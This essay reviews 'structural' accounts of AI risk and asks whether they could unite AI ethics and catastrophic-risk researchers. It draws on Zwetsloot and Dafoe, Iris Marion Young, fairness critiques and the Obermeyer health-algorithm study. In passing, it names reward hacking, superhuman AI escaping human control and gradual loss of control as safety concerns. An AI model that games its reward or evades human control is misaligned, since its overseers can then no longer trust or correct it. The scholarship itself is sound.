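# Structural AI risk as common ground between AI ethics and catastrophic-risk researchers

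## What is a structural account of AI risk, and which two groups might it have joined?

A structural account of AI risk explains harm from artificial intelligence in terms of the incentives, institutions and power relations around the technology. The more familiar explanations are that a system malfunctioned or that somebody used it for a bad purpose. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) called this wider view a "structural perspective", and people who work on AI governance have kept the name.

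Two research communities had reason to want such an account. AI ethics studies the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI. AI safety studies how to prevent AI systems from causing harm through failure, misuse or loss of control. Catastrophic-risk researchers are a smaller group, working partly in AI safety and partly in AI governance, whose main concern is civilisation-scale harm or human extinction. They and AI ethics researchers have argued for years over which harms deserve attention and money. But both groups object to companies building powerful systems with few outside checks, so it seems both could accept a theory that treats competition and concentrated power as the root causes of AI risk.

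### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics took shape at conferences. According to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), researchers interested in fair machine learning first gathered at a workshop called FAT/ML, which grew into the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) started around the same time. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) ranks FAccT and AIES as the field's top two venues. Researchers who publish there draw on applied ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how technologies and institutions shape each other.

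AI ethics researchers ask whether a system makes more mistakes about one group of people than another, who is responsible for the harm, and whether the people affected can understand and contest a decision. Some of this work is mathematical. A designer can require a model to treat similar individuals alike, or to equalise acceptance or error rates between groups. Some of these criteria cannot be met at the same time, so choosing one is a moral decision. Much of the rest is sociotechnical, meaning that researchers study a technology and the people, organisations and rules around it as one system. They prefer evidence of harm from systems already in use, although *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), a study of the FAccT conference's output, concluded that the field still needed stronger connections to real-world practices and the people involved in them.

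AI safety developed largely outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the early arguments that a superhuman AI might escape human control. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* recast this concern as a set of engineering problems, as Roytburg and Miller (2025) recount in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. The five problems included reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. Much of the money and many of the recruits came through effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where a donation does the most good. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture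 of AI safety*, describe a community that sustains itself through web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. To compare AI ethics and AI safety, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES for ethics, but for safety it had to extend an older collection with papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Much safety research first appears as preprints or as posts on the forum LessWrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that this is usually because people who expect superhuman AI within a few years find even a three-month wait for a conference too long. As a result, readers rely on other signals of quality. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites a study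 by Ahmed and colleagues for the point that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation.

The two groups also ask different questions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe safety work as mostly anticipatory, starting from what systems may become able to do. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) names forecasting as a common feature of safety work. Nobody can measure a catastrophe that has not happened the way an auditor can measure a deployed system's error rates. According to Roytburg and Miller, the remaining difference is in how the groups diagnose failures. Safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, and ethics researchers to a social system that feeds old inequalities into the machine. If a hiring model marks down women, the safety researcher asks what the training process rewarded, while the ethics researcher asks whose past hiring decisions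 supplied the data and who gains from using them again.

These are tendencies, and the groups overlap. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses the names "AI-Ethics community" and "AI-Safety community" explicitly for convenience, and adds that AI alignment, the effort to make systems act on human values, sometimes counts as a third camp and sometimes as part of either. In their sample of conference papers, Roytburg and Miller classified about half of the authors with at least two papers (2,328 of 4,564) as "mixed". That figure overstates the overlap, since they sorted people by keywords and one keyword from the other side was enough. Some work also clearly crosses between the groups. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) presents itself as responsible-AI research and takes its method from safety science, the study of how organisations let disasters happen.

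"AI safety" covers far more than catastrophe. An earlier review, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), examined 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data. The search terms included "robust", which was bound to bring in many such papers, but the review also excluded papers that gave no safety motive. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should include any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and private concentrations of power. They think many safety researchers would probably accept this definition if asked, but that people in the field often talk and behave in ways that conflict with it. Researchers who make image classifiers robust to blurry photographs have no particular quarrel with AI ethics or with catastrophic-risk researchers,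 so those were the two groups the structural account had to join.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their article on 11 February 2019 in Lawfare, an outlet for national security law and policy. Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which researched existential risk, and Zwetsloot was affiliated with it. Governments had by then adopted nearly 20 national AI plans, and the analysts advising them mostly sorted risks into misuse, where a person uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Faking a video or steering a bomb-carrying drone would be misuse, while a self-driving car misreading the road would be an accident.

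Zwetsloot and Dafoe accepted both ideas but argued that they cover only the last step in the chain of causes, either the person who misused the tool or the system that failed. Policymakers are therefore led to remedies for that step, such as ethics guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. Causal chains are often much longer, with more places to intervene.

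Their example is the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause it. Mobilisation by rail depended on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. States acting largely out of fear and uncertainty then ended up in a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example still works because the railways were not misused and ran as intended.

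The word "structural" comes from social scientists' distinction between structure, the environment and incentives in which people act, and agency, what a particular person does. Zwetsloot and Dafoe test for structural risk by asking how much the chance of harm would drop if one agent behaved differently. It should drop a good deal on the misuse view if a malicious user lost their motive or access, and on the accident view if an engineer were more careful or competent. The structural perspective applies where it would hardly drop at all, because someone else in the same position would do much the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

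Causation runs in two directions, and one is that AI can change the structure. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack, and better data processing might let one state track missiles and submarines that used to be safe. Even a purely defensive rival would then feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. AI would have raised the risk of war even if the resulting war involved no AI weapons. The article makes a similar case about cyber operations, and adds in one sentence that AI could favour monopolies, displace workers and erode privacy.

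Structure can also shape what people do with AI. The main example is a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had deliberately switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make their car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

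Uber fits the one-agent test less neatly than the railways do. A single engineer who insisted on keeping the brake enabled might have saved a life, and much of the career pressure came from one executive's decision. But one person deciding differently would not have changed the chance that another team, at Uber or a rival, would make the same trade-off a month later. The test gives different results for one crash and for the rate of crashes, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who write about the "level of risk", mean the rate.

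Legislatures, agencies and courts can change such pressures within a country through regulation and liability, but no authority can do so between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a US defence policymaker, who thought that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from machine speed. This is a race dynamic, in which competition pushes each side into risks that all would prefer to avoid. Catastrophic-risk researchers have used this part of the structural account more than any other.

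### Whom the article invited

In the article, Zwetsloot and Dafoe advised spending more time on collective norms and institutions, citing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as proof that states sometimes manage to establish them. They also recommended involving a wider range of experts. Those worried about misuse were already consulting biotechnology experts, those worried about accidents were consulting machine-learning engineers, and many initiatives included ethicists. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add social scientists and historians, because many of these scholars study harms that can occur without anyone wanting them, such as climate change, segregation and war.

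Segregation is the only example on that list that scholars of racial discrimination would consider part of their field. They might also dispute the example, since governments and banks in the United States deliberately imposed much of the country's segregation. Still, the invitation was open to the kind of people who attend FAccT.

A few sentences later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe partly retract this. They observe that many "AI for good" projects work within one company or one country, and they call this appropriate for risks like "accidental algorithmic bias", but say that unilateral action can't address other significant risks. The word "accidental" puts bias in the category of accidents, which the article set out to supplement, and implies that the responsible organisation can correct it by taking more care. This is a passing clause, though, and thin evidence for a considered view of bias. Read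 charitably, it may mean only that fixing a biased model doesn't require a treaty, and the mention of countries even leaves room for an institutional remedy such as anti-discrimination law.

Their own test, whether a change in one agent's behaviour would reduce the harm, gives a different result when applied to a case of bias. Suppose a lender discovers that its credit model wrongly turns down people from poor neighbourhoods, and fixes it. If every other lender buys scores based on the same repayment histories, and those histories reflect decades of unequal access to credit, the applicants' prospects barely change. Fairness scholars had their own terms for this, including Iris Marion Young's "structural injustice", which means unjust disadvantage that many people produce by following accepted rules, without any one wrongdoer.

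That is why the classification matters for an alliance. If bias is structural, fairness researchers have already worked on the same type of problem and can contribute cases and methods. If bias is an accident, a competent company can fix it by itself, and the remaining structural questions are about deterrence, arms races and markets. Social scientists would be welcome to help with those, but the alliance would not address bias, the central topic of AI ethics.

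### A lens, and then a category again

People soon used "structural risk" for several different things. Sam Clarke, a governance researcher, tried to clarify the term with Jess Whittlestone's help. Their *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) argues that structure is first of all a lens for examining risks. Almost any risk, including accidents and misuse, has structural causes if you look for them. Misuse has a structural cause when, for example, academic incentives to publish spread a language model that somebody later uses for mass misinformation. The question of what share of existential risk is "structural" therefore has no sensible answer, but one can ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a given risk, compared with other measures.

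They keep two groupings, which match the two directions set out in 2019. "AI risks with structural causes" include the Uber crash and a slow loss of control, in which competent and well-meaning people hand more and more decisions to AI systems because anyone who refuses falls behind economically or militarily. "Non-AI risks partly caused by AI" include nuclear instability and monopolistic markets. Clarke later became less enthusiastic about the whole framework, and wrote in the comments that it mostly adds confusing abstraction. Clarke's reasons were that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often all three, and that nobody can say what "mostly incentives" means.

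Clarke and Whittlestone also define structural causes as incentives that make even competent, well-intentioned actors more likely to do harm. This definition is clear and usable, but much narrower than a sociologist's idea of structure, which would include law, inherited wealth and who gets to define the problem.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023) objects to dividing existential risk ("x-risk") from AI into accidents and misuse. Krueger thinks the large majority of this risk is structural, as it is with climate change. In Krueger's view, calling a future disaster an accident excuses developers who should have known better, including some who did know. Calling it misuse suggests that someone intended the harm, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world but plenty of people will accept some risk to everyone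 in exchange for a large personal benefit. Krueger expects negligence, under incentives that reward it.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the connotations are the opposite. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was at fault. Krueger granted that this was a good point. I think it matters even more for an alliance, though it is already obvious from the name of FAccT, since a field with "accountability" in its title will be reluctant to adopt a word that implies nobody is to blame.

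Elsewhere in the same thread, Krueger argued that safety researchers should keep "do unsavory things" separate from "cause human extinction" and concentrate on extinction, because the lesser harms easily become too political and make coordination harder. So one of the firmest advocates of the structural view among catastrophic-risk researchers wanted to apply it to extinction and was wary of including the harms that AI ethics studies.

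Two years later, Shah was the lead author of Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of highly general AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), and Dafoe was a co-author. The plan lists structural risks beside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. It defines them with an extended version of the 2019 test, as harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems and that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. The plan describes this category as much bigger than the others but puts it out of scope, because addressing it often requires new norms or institutions that a developer cannot easily supply. That is reasonable for a technical plan, but it makes structure a category of risk again rather than a way of looking at risk.

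The most elaborate version comes from Kyle Kilian of the Transformative Futures Institute. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, which a revision of May 2025 updated, builds on Clarke's two groupings and adds a third:

- Antecedent structural causes are conditions that already exist and make AI more dangerous. Kilian's examples are a race that leads a company to release an untested model, and open-source norms that spread powerful systems to hostile states.
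- Antecedent AI system causes start with the technology, as when recommendation algorithms polarise an electorate or AI lowers the skill needed to design a weapon.
- Deleterious feedback loops are cycles in which each side's response worsens the other's position. Companies cut corners on safety to stay ahead of rivals, for instance, while national security worries lead states to invest more in AI, and that investment feeds the commercial race in turn.

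Kilian admits that the risks are hard to sort, because every interaction sets off others and it is unclear which comes first. Trust, power and incentives drive all three classes of risk, and they operate at every level from the individual to the world. To track these drivers, Kilian proposes an index like the ones investors use for political risk. It would combine measures of how fast AI spreads, how deeply firms and armies integrate it, how policy responds and how dependent people become. Simulations and war games would then show how the drivers interact. Kilian offers the index as a design and reports no scores, so the framework's predictive power has not yet been shown.

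Kilian's attention to power and trust is closer to the concerns of AI ethics than a definition based on incentives alone. But the original abstract addressed a different audience, policymakers and national security officials. The revised abstract speaks more broadly of institutional resilience, but most of the worked examples still concern deterrence, military procurement and rivalry with China. One exception is the argument that the race ties governments to a handful of technology companies, in a subtle form of state capture. Here Kilian cites Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute and a prominent figure in AI ethics.

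## What did fairness and technology-studies scholars already mean by structural harm?

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their article in February 2019, many scholars who might have joined them already had structural accounts of harm. Political philosophers had explained how injustice can happen without a culprit. Researchers in science and technology studies (STS) had already criticised an earlier wave of AI research. The AI Now Institute, which Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford had founded in 2017, was studying what AI does to workers, rights and public institutions.

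### An injustice without a culprit

Iris Marion Young's (2003) lecture *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* starts with the story of Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer buys her run-down building to turn it into condominiums. She already spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for a home nearer the mall, and a letting agent goes out of his way to help her. But the few apartments there are expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She puts her savings into a car so she can live further out, and settles for a small apartment forty-five minutes' drive from work. Then the landlord asks for a deposit of three months' rent, as landlords there typically do. She no longer has the money and may become homeless.

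Young argues that Sandy suffers an injustice. She has done nothing wrong, and her trouble is more than bad luck, because anyone could predict that this sort of housing market would leave some people without a decent home. Yet the agent, the developer and the landlords all followed the law and accepted practice, so the injustice is structural. The structure includes rules, habits and physical things like the highways that earlier planners built. People keep it going by acting within it. For example, Sandy prefers the suburbs partly because everyone else does, and that shared preference helps to price her out.

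Courts and everyday morality mostly use what Young calls a liability model of responsibility, under which the agent who voluntarily and knowingly caused a past harm is responsible for it and everybody else is usually cleared. Young keeps this model for specific wrongs, such as banks refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. It fails for the general housing shortage, since nobody can trace which condominium buyer displaced which tenant. Young therefore adds "political responsibility", a shared responsibility among everyone who contributes to the process behind the harm. They are responsible for changing that process in the future, without being blamed for it, and have some discretion about what to do. Avoiding blame also has a practical benefit, because people who feel accused become defensive, and reform often needs their cooperation.

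Rohin Shah has complained that the word "structural" suggests nobody was at fault. Young would agree that no particular person is to blame for the shortage, but would say that people are still responsible for it.

One worry about Young's account is that it makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. Young answers that people should weigh how their actions connect to the injustice, how much power they have over it, how much they gain from it, and how strong an interest they have in change. In *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, the philosopher Mattias Gunnemyr objects to the foundation of the account, arguing that participation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of responsibility. If he is right, a legislature that never bought or used unfair software might still owe something to the people the software harmed.

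### Five traps for fairness research

In the 1990s STS scholars, among them Lucy Suchman and Phil Agre, argued that the culture of computer science was defeating the social goals of AI research. Selbst, boyd and colleagues brought that criticism to machine-learning research on fairness in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They presented the paper at the conference now called FAccT at the end of January 2019, less than two weeks before the Lawfare article appeared.

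"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" criticizes abstraction, the programmer's habit of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. It argues that fairness is a property of a social system, such as a court or a labour market, so calling a model fair by itself is a category error. It names five traps that follow from this error. Most of its examples come from software that predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court.

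Suppose the vendor guarantees that the scores keep racial disparities below some limit. But judges decide who goes to jail, and they follow such scores inconsistently. If they depart from the scores more often for one group, the guarantee may not limit disparities in who is jailed. This is the framing trap, a failure to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. The portability trap is moving the same tool to a setting where its assumptions no longer hold, possibly just the next court district.

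The formalism trap is treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. Legality often depends on reasons. Firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. A formula also can't determine which mistakes matter most. Wrongly passing a job candidate means an extra interview for the employer, while wrongly flagging a defendant can keep that person locked up.

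The ripple effect trap is also a failure to consider how people change their behaviour once the software is in use. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion. At sentencing, a dangerousness score may lead courts to focus on keeping people off the streets and neglect unquantified purposes of punishment, such as rehabilitation. The last is the solutionism trap, in which designers start with the technology and never ask whether to build it.

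Selbst and colleagues recommend drawing the system's boundary to include at least one social element as well as a technical one. They cite the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French-designed light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villages would share a generator or how people would pay for electricity. Other STS work cited in the paper deals more directly with power, describing how managers use new technology to strengthen their own position and how companies with a stake in a design can get a problem declared solved when it isn't. A vendor that builds a fairness formula into its product and then calls the product fair would be doing the latter.

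The paper helps diagnose failures but doesn't estimate how often each trap does harm. It also criticises its authors' own field, including some of their own work. Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the two computer scientists among them, had helped develop one of the methods it gives as an example of excessive portability.

### What a fairness measure cannot register

The mathematics shows where the critics' problem enters. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, set out a widely used criterion called equalised odds:

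$$P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=a, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=a', Y=y)$$

Here $A$ is a person's group, $Y$ the true outcome and $\hat{Y}$ the model's prediction. Equalised odds requires that, among people whose true outcome is $y$, the model predicts $y$ equally often in every group. A rival criterion, calibration, requires that, among people for whom the model predicts $y$, the same share of each group turns out to have that outcome. A dispute about COMPAS, a score for the likelihood that a prisoner will reoffend, involved both criteria. Journalists at ProPublica showed that the score violated equalised odds, and its maker, Northpointe, replied that it was calibrated. Both claims could be true, since the two criteria usually conflict.

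Both criteria take the recorded outcome $Y$ as given. If police are quicker to decide that minority parolees have broken their conditions, $Y$ already contains that unfairness, and a model can satisfy the equation while reproducing it.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who later co-wrote *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, turned this difficulty into a general argument in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022). Kasirzadeh argues that fairness measures rest on ideals of distributive justice, because they compare how a model distributes loans, errors or other benefits and burdens among groups. Young and other feminist philosophers had argued that such comparisons miss the processes that put people in their positions. A measure computed from the model's decisions therefore does not capture structural injustice. Kasirzadeh's example, a loan case about a woman called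 Mandy, follows the pattern of Sandy's story.

Kusner and Loftus's *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (2020) describes a similar case. A lender passes a test called equality of opportunity if it grants loans to the same percentage of disabled and non-disabled people who are able to repay. But if employers discriminate against disabled people, fewer of them will be able to repay, and the test doesn't measure this harm.

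Kusner and Loftus, who are technical researchers, recommend causal models, which represent how each variable affects the others and can estimate how far discrimination has distorted the data. But if ethnic origin influences nearly everything in the model, they think the institution needs fundamental change and an algorithm would only hide that need.

Other critics doubted that the variables themselves made sense. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021), on AI in education, draws on work by Hanna and colleagues, who objected that fairness criteria treat racial groups as interchangeable categories and so leave out the hierarchy between them. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) called for a move from formal to substantive fairness, which accounts for the social conditions around a decision. By 2022, AI ethics researchers had long disagreed about whether much of their field's work was too narrowly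 technical. The critics had a good case against treating a metric as proof of fairness, but that doesn't show that technical corrections achieve little.

### The health-care algorithm

The best test of that is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019). American hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients for "care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. Researchers can rarely examine how these tools work, but this team had one tool's inputs, scores and training objective, along with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital.

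The hospital automatically put forward anyone at or above the 97th percentile of risk for extra help. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help. The software, which did not use race, predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for example, those costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

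The bias came from using cost as a proxy for need. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that an accurate prediction of cost is therefore bound to be a racially biased prediction of health. Checking the tool's calibration against costs would not have revealed this bias.

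To see how much the choice of target mattered, the team trained three new models the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
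| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share, but identified expensive patients moderately less well. The study's most quoted figure is a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5% of automatically selected patients, which comes from a simulation of removing the disparity. The simulation replaces healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups are equally ill at the margin. It uses patients' actual illnesses, which a real model has to predict.

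Human review did little to help. Doctors considered patients above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of those eventually enrolled were Black. Random selection at the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance, while choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. This supports Selbst and colleagues' warning that one has to study the people around a tool as well as the tool, although here the problem was that the doctors changed the outcome so little.

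The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million of its own patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost target with an index of health and cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758. The company and the researchers planned to start using an improved version.

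So one company could remove most of the measured bias by changing what its software predicted, without a new theory of justice or reform of American medicine. Critics of technical fairness work should count this as a success. It also fits *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, which attributes the failure to a mismatch between target and proxy rather than to model bias in the usual sense.

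The correction leaves the $1,801 gap in place. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for it, including poor transport, inflexible jobs, doctors' prejudices, and distrust of medicine rooted in episodes such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated. A new target gets more Black patients into a programme that enrolled people in 1.3% of the sample's records, but it does not improve access to care for patients outside the programme.

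The sociologist Ruha Benjamin made this the main point of *Assessing risk, automating racism* (2019), a commentary in the same issue of Science. She imagines the tool assessing Henrietta Lacks, the Black woman whose cancer cells doctors took without her consent in 1951. The tool underestimates Lacks's needs because hospitals have spent less on Black patients, so staff send her home and her health collapses. In *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (2022), Lin and Chen put the idea in Young's terms, writing that AI bias is a structural injustice when AI systems interact with other social factors to worsen existing inequalities.

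Even the choice of target was partly constrained. The Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost, so a different vendor would probably have chosen cost too.

### Who controls the systems

Other scholars started from ownership. In *Anatomy of an AI System* (2018), Crawford and the designer Vladan Joler followed a single Amazon Echo speaker from the mining of its metals through factory work and data collection to electronic waste. Crawford's book *Atlas of AI* (2021) extended this analysis to AI as a whole, describing it as an extractive industry that takes minerals, cheap labour and personal data. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Whittaker argued that the previous decade's progress had depended on data and computing power that a few technology companies already controlled. University researchers came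 to rely on these companies, which gave them influence over the questions academics asked.

This strand, known as the political economy of AI, treats a biased hiring tool as one symptom of a larger problem. An employer could make the tool even-handed and still use it to monitor staff, weaken their bargaining position and send their data to a supplier they never chose. No fairness measure would detect these harms, because they affect everyone equally.

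*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), the AI Now Institute's review of the industry that year, brought these arguments together. AI Now describes AI as a means for major technology firms to consolidate power, harming workers, public services and democracy. It also argues that talk of artificial general intelligence, competition between nations and inevitable progress hides this concentration. AI Now therefore treats national rivalry partly as an excuse, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat it as a source of danger. AI Now's summary adds that people not only use AI but also have it used on them. For example, a claimant whose benefits are cut off by a government algorithm can't switch to a rival product.

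The contributors give an idea of the intended coalition. They include Whittaker, by then at the messaging service Signal, along with critics of corporate monopoly from the Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project. The full report also credits the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Abeba Birhane, a labour centre at Berkeley, and a group of Amazon employees who campaign on climate.

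Claims about corporate power are harder to test than claims about a training target, and the health-care case gives some reason to be cautious about them. Obermeyer and colleagues note that non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies also build cost-predicting tools, so breaking up the vendors would not necessarily have produced a better one. Corporate control better explains why outsiders could seldom inspect such tools.

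### Causes, victims and remedies

In this tradition, the cause of a harm is typically an ordinary arrangement working as intended, such as a deposit rule, a billing record or a business model. That raises the question of when background injustice makes an algorithm unfair, since almost every algorithm is used where some injustice already exists. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two policing systems. One uses cameras to detect crimes in progress and sends a patrol, and the other predicts crime from historical records. Both may burden minorities more than other people. But a camera's report of a crime would also be good evidence in a just society, while the historical patterns predict crime only because of past injustice. On this test, the predictive system has the more serious fairness problem.

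The victims are mostly people alive now who were already disadvantaged, such as tenants, patients, defendants and low-paid workers. Young thinks these people often understand the sources of an injustice best and should have particular influence in movements to end it. Naudts (2024) brought this part of Young's work to FAccT and proposed institutions where people affected by digital systems can voice their needs and be heard. Selbst and colleagues had made a related complaint that in their own field, researchers and vendors decide what "fair" means while the people subject to the software have little say.

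Remedies range from changing a training target or rejecting the software altogether to labour organising and limits on corporate power. Young considers the state one of the most effective means of changing structures, provided communities actively support what it does.

The tradition is divided about blame. Young warned that accusations can drive away the people a reform needs, and she thought structural injustice had no identifiable perpetrator. AI Now, however, names an industry and calls the people who run it oligarchs. Young's account leaves some room for this, because she gives more responsibility to people with more power and expects that the less powerful will often have to pressure them. But she constructed Sandy's story so that there was no one to oppose, and a campaign against a handful of companies needs opponents.

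## Which joint research agendas were proposed, and what became of them?

Proposals for joint work between AI ethics and catastrophic-risk researchers came before the structural account. The early ones contained little about incentives or power, and were mostly meant to end the two groups' argument over whether present or future AI deserved more attention.

### Near-term and long-term AI

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". Seth Baum worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, but he tried to explain both views without favouring either. Many futurists start from the principle that all lives count equally, including future ones. Far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so these futurists look for anything that could change the course of civilisation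 and treat other issues as details. Baum found it ironic that the same principle leads other people to oppose racial bias. Presentists prefer to work on existing systems, and some worried that talk of superhuman machines would discredit their field.

Baum thought the more important division was between "societalists", who want to develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who want to develop it for its own sake. Societalists from both camps could make concern for society normal among AI researchers, do technical research that applies to AI of any period, and work on policy. Baum's example of such research was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose lead author had said that its problems mattered for both near-term and long-term systems. Baum also expected that regulating today's AI would give lawyers and officials experience they could later use on more powerful systems.

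Baum rewrote a passage from a 2016 newspaper article by Kate Crawford to show how the dispute might change. Crawford had called worry about superhuman AI a distraction from the sexism and racism built into algorithms. In Baum's version, celebrating AI as an intellectual triumph is the distraction. The list of neglected problems still begins with inequality but ends with a possible threat to human existence.

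This plan relies heavily on changing what researchers want. That might not be enough under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk, because a conscientious researcher who holds back a product may lose the market to a rival. Norms can change the incentives if nearly everyone shares them, and Baum wanted to persuade whole communities at once. But the proposal would help little if companies overrule researchers who already care about society.

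In January 2019, a month before the Lawfare article, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that each group could use the other's work. They wrote that researchers concerned with the long term should follow current issues, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could affect what happens much later. Researchers concerned with the short term could benefit from the other group's forecasting and contingency planning.

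A year later the journal asked Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh how the topic had developed, in an interview collected in Rich, Rudin and colleagues' *AI reflections in 2019* (2020). He mentioned the Partnership on AI, a consortium founded by large technology companies, as a place where researchers with different time horizons shared methods. They had begun discussing publication norms there, including whether to release an AI system that people could also use for harm. OpenAI's decision to delay releasing its language model GPT-2 had made this question topical.

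ÓhÉigeartaigh also reported a reader's observation that many near-term issues are political by nature because they involve specific actors, power structures and existing inequalities. He hoped to keep this "politicisation" from carrying across to longer-term issues where possible. He may only have wanted to keep partisan fights away from problems that need international cooperation, which he also called for in the interview. But many AI ethics researchers study specific actors, power structures and inequalities, so an agenda that left these subjects out would have had little to offer the AI Now Institute.

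Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, doubted that the division between near and long term made sense. They found that people used the two words for at least four different things:

- Capabilities: whether to study current AI or much more advanced AI.
- Impacts: whether to study immediate effects or effects much further in the future.
- Certainty: whether to work on well-understood problems or more speculative ones.
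- Extremity: whether to consider harms of every size or give priority to the largest.

Each of the four is a matter of degree, and people can combine them in many ways, for example by studying the distant effects of present technology. Confusing them also led people to argue past one another. Nick Bostrom's warnings did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon, but the AI researcher Oren Etzioni had answered them by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two men really disagreed about whether it was important, and possible, to work on the problem now.

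Prunkl and Whittlestone also placed research groups on a chart with capabilities on one axis and impacts on the other. They put AI Now in the corner for current systems and immediate effects. The Oxford governance centre that Dafoe directed was mostly concerned with long-term effects, from systems at every level of capability. They put their own work in the less crowded area of longer-term effects from fairly near-term systems. One question in that area is whether injustices from today's algorithms could cause irreversible inequality, a possibility that later work on accumulative existential risk developed.

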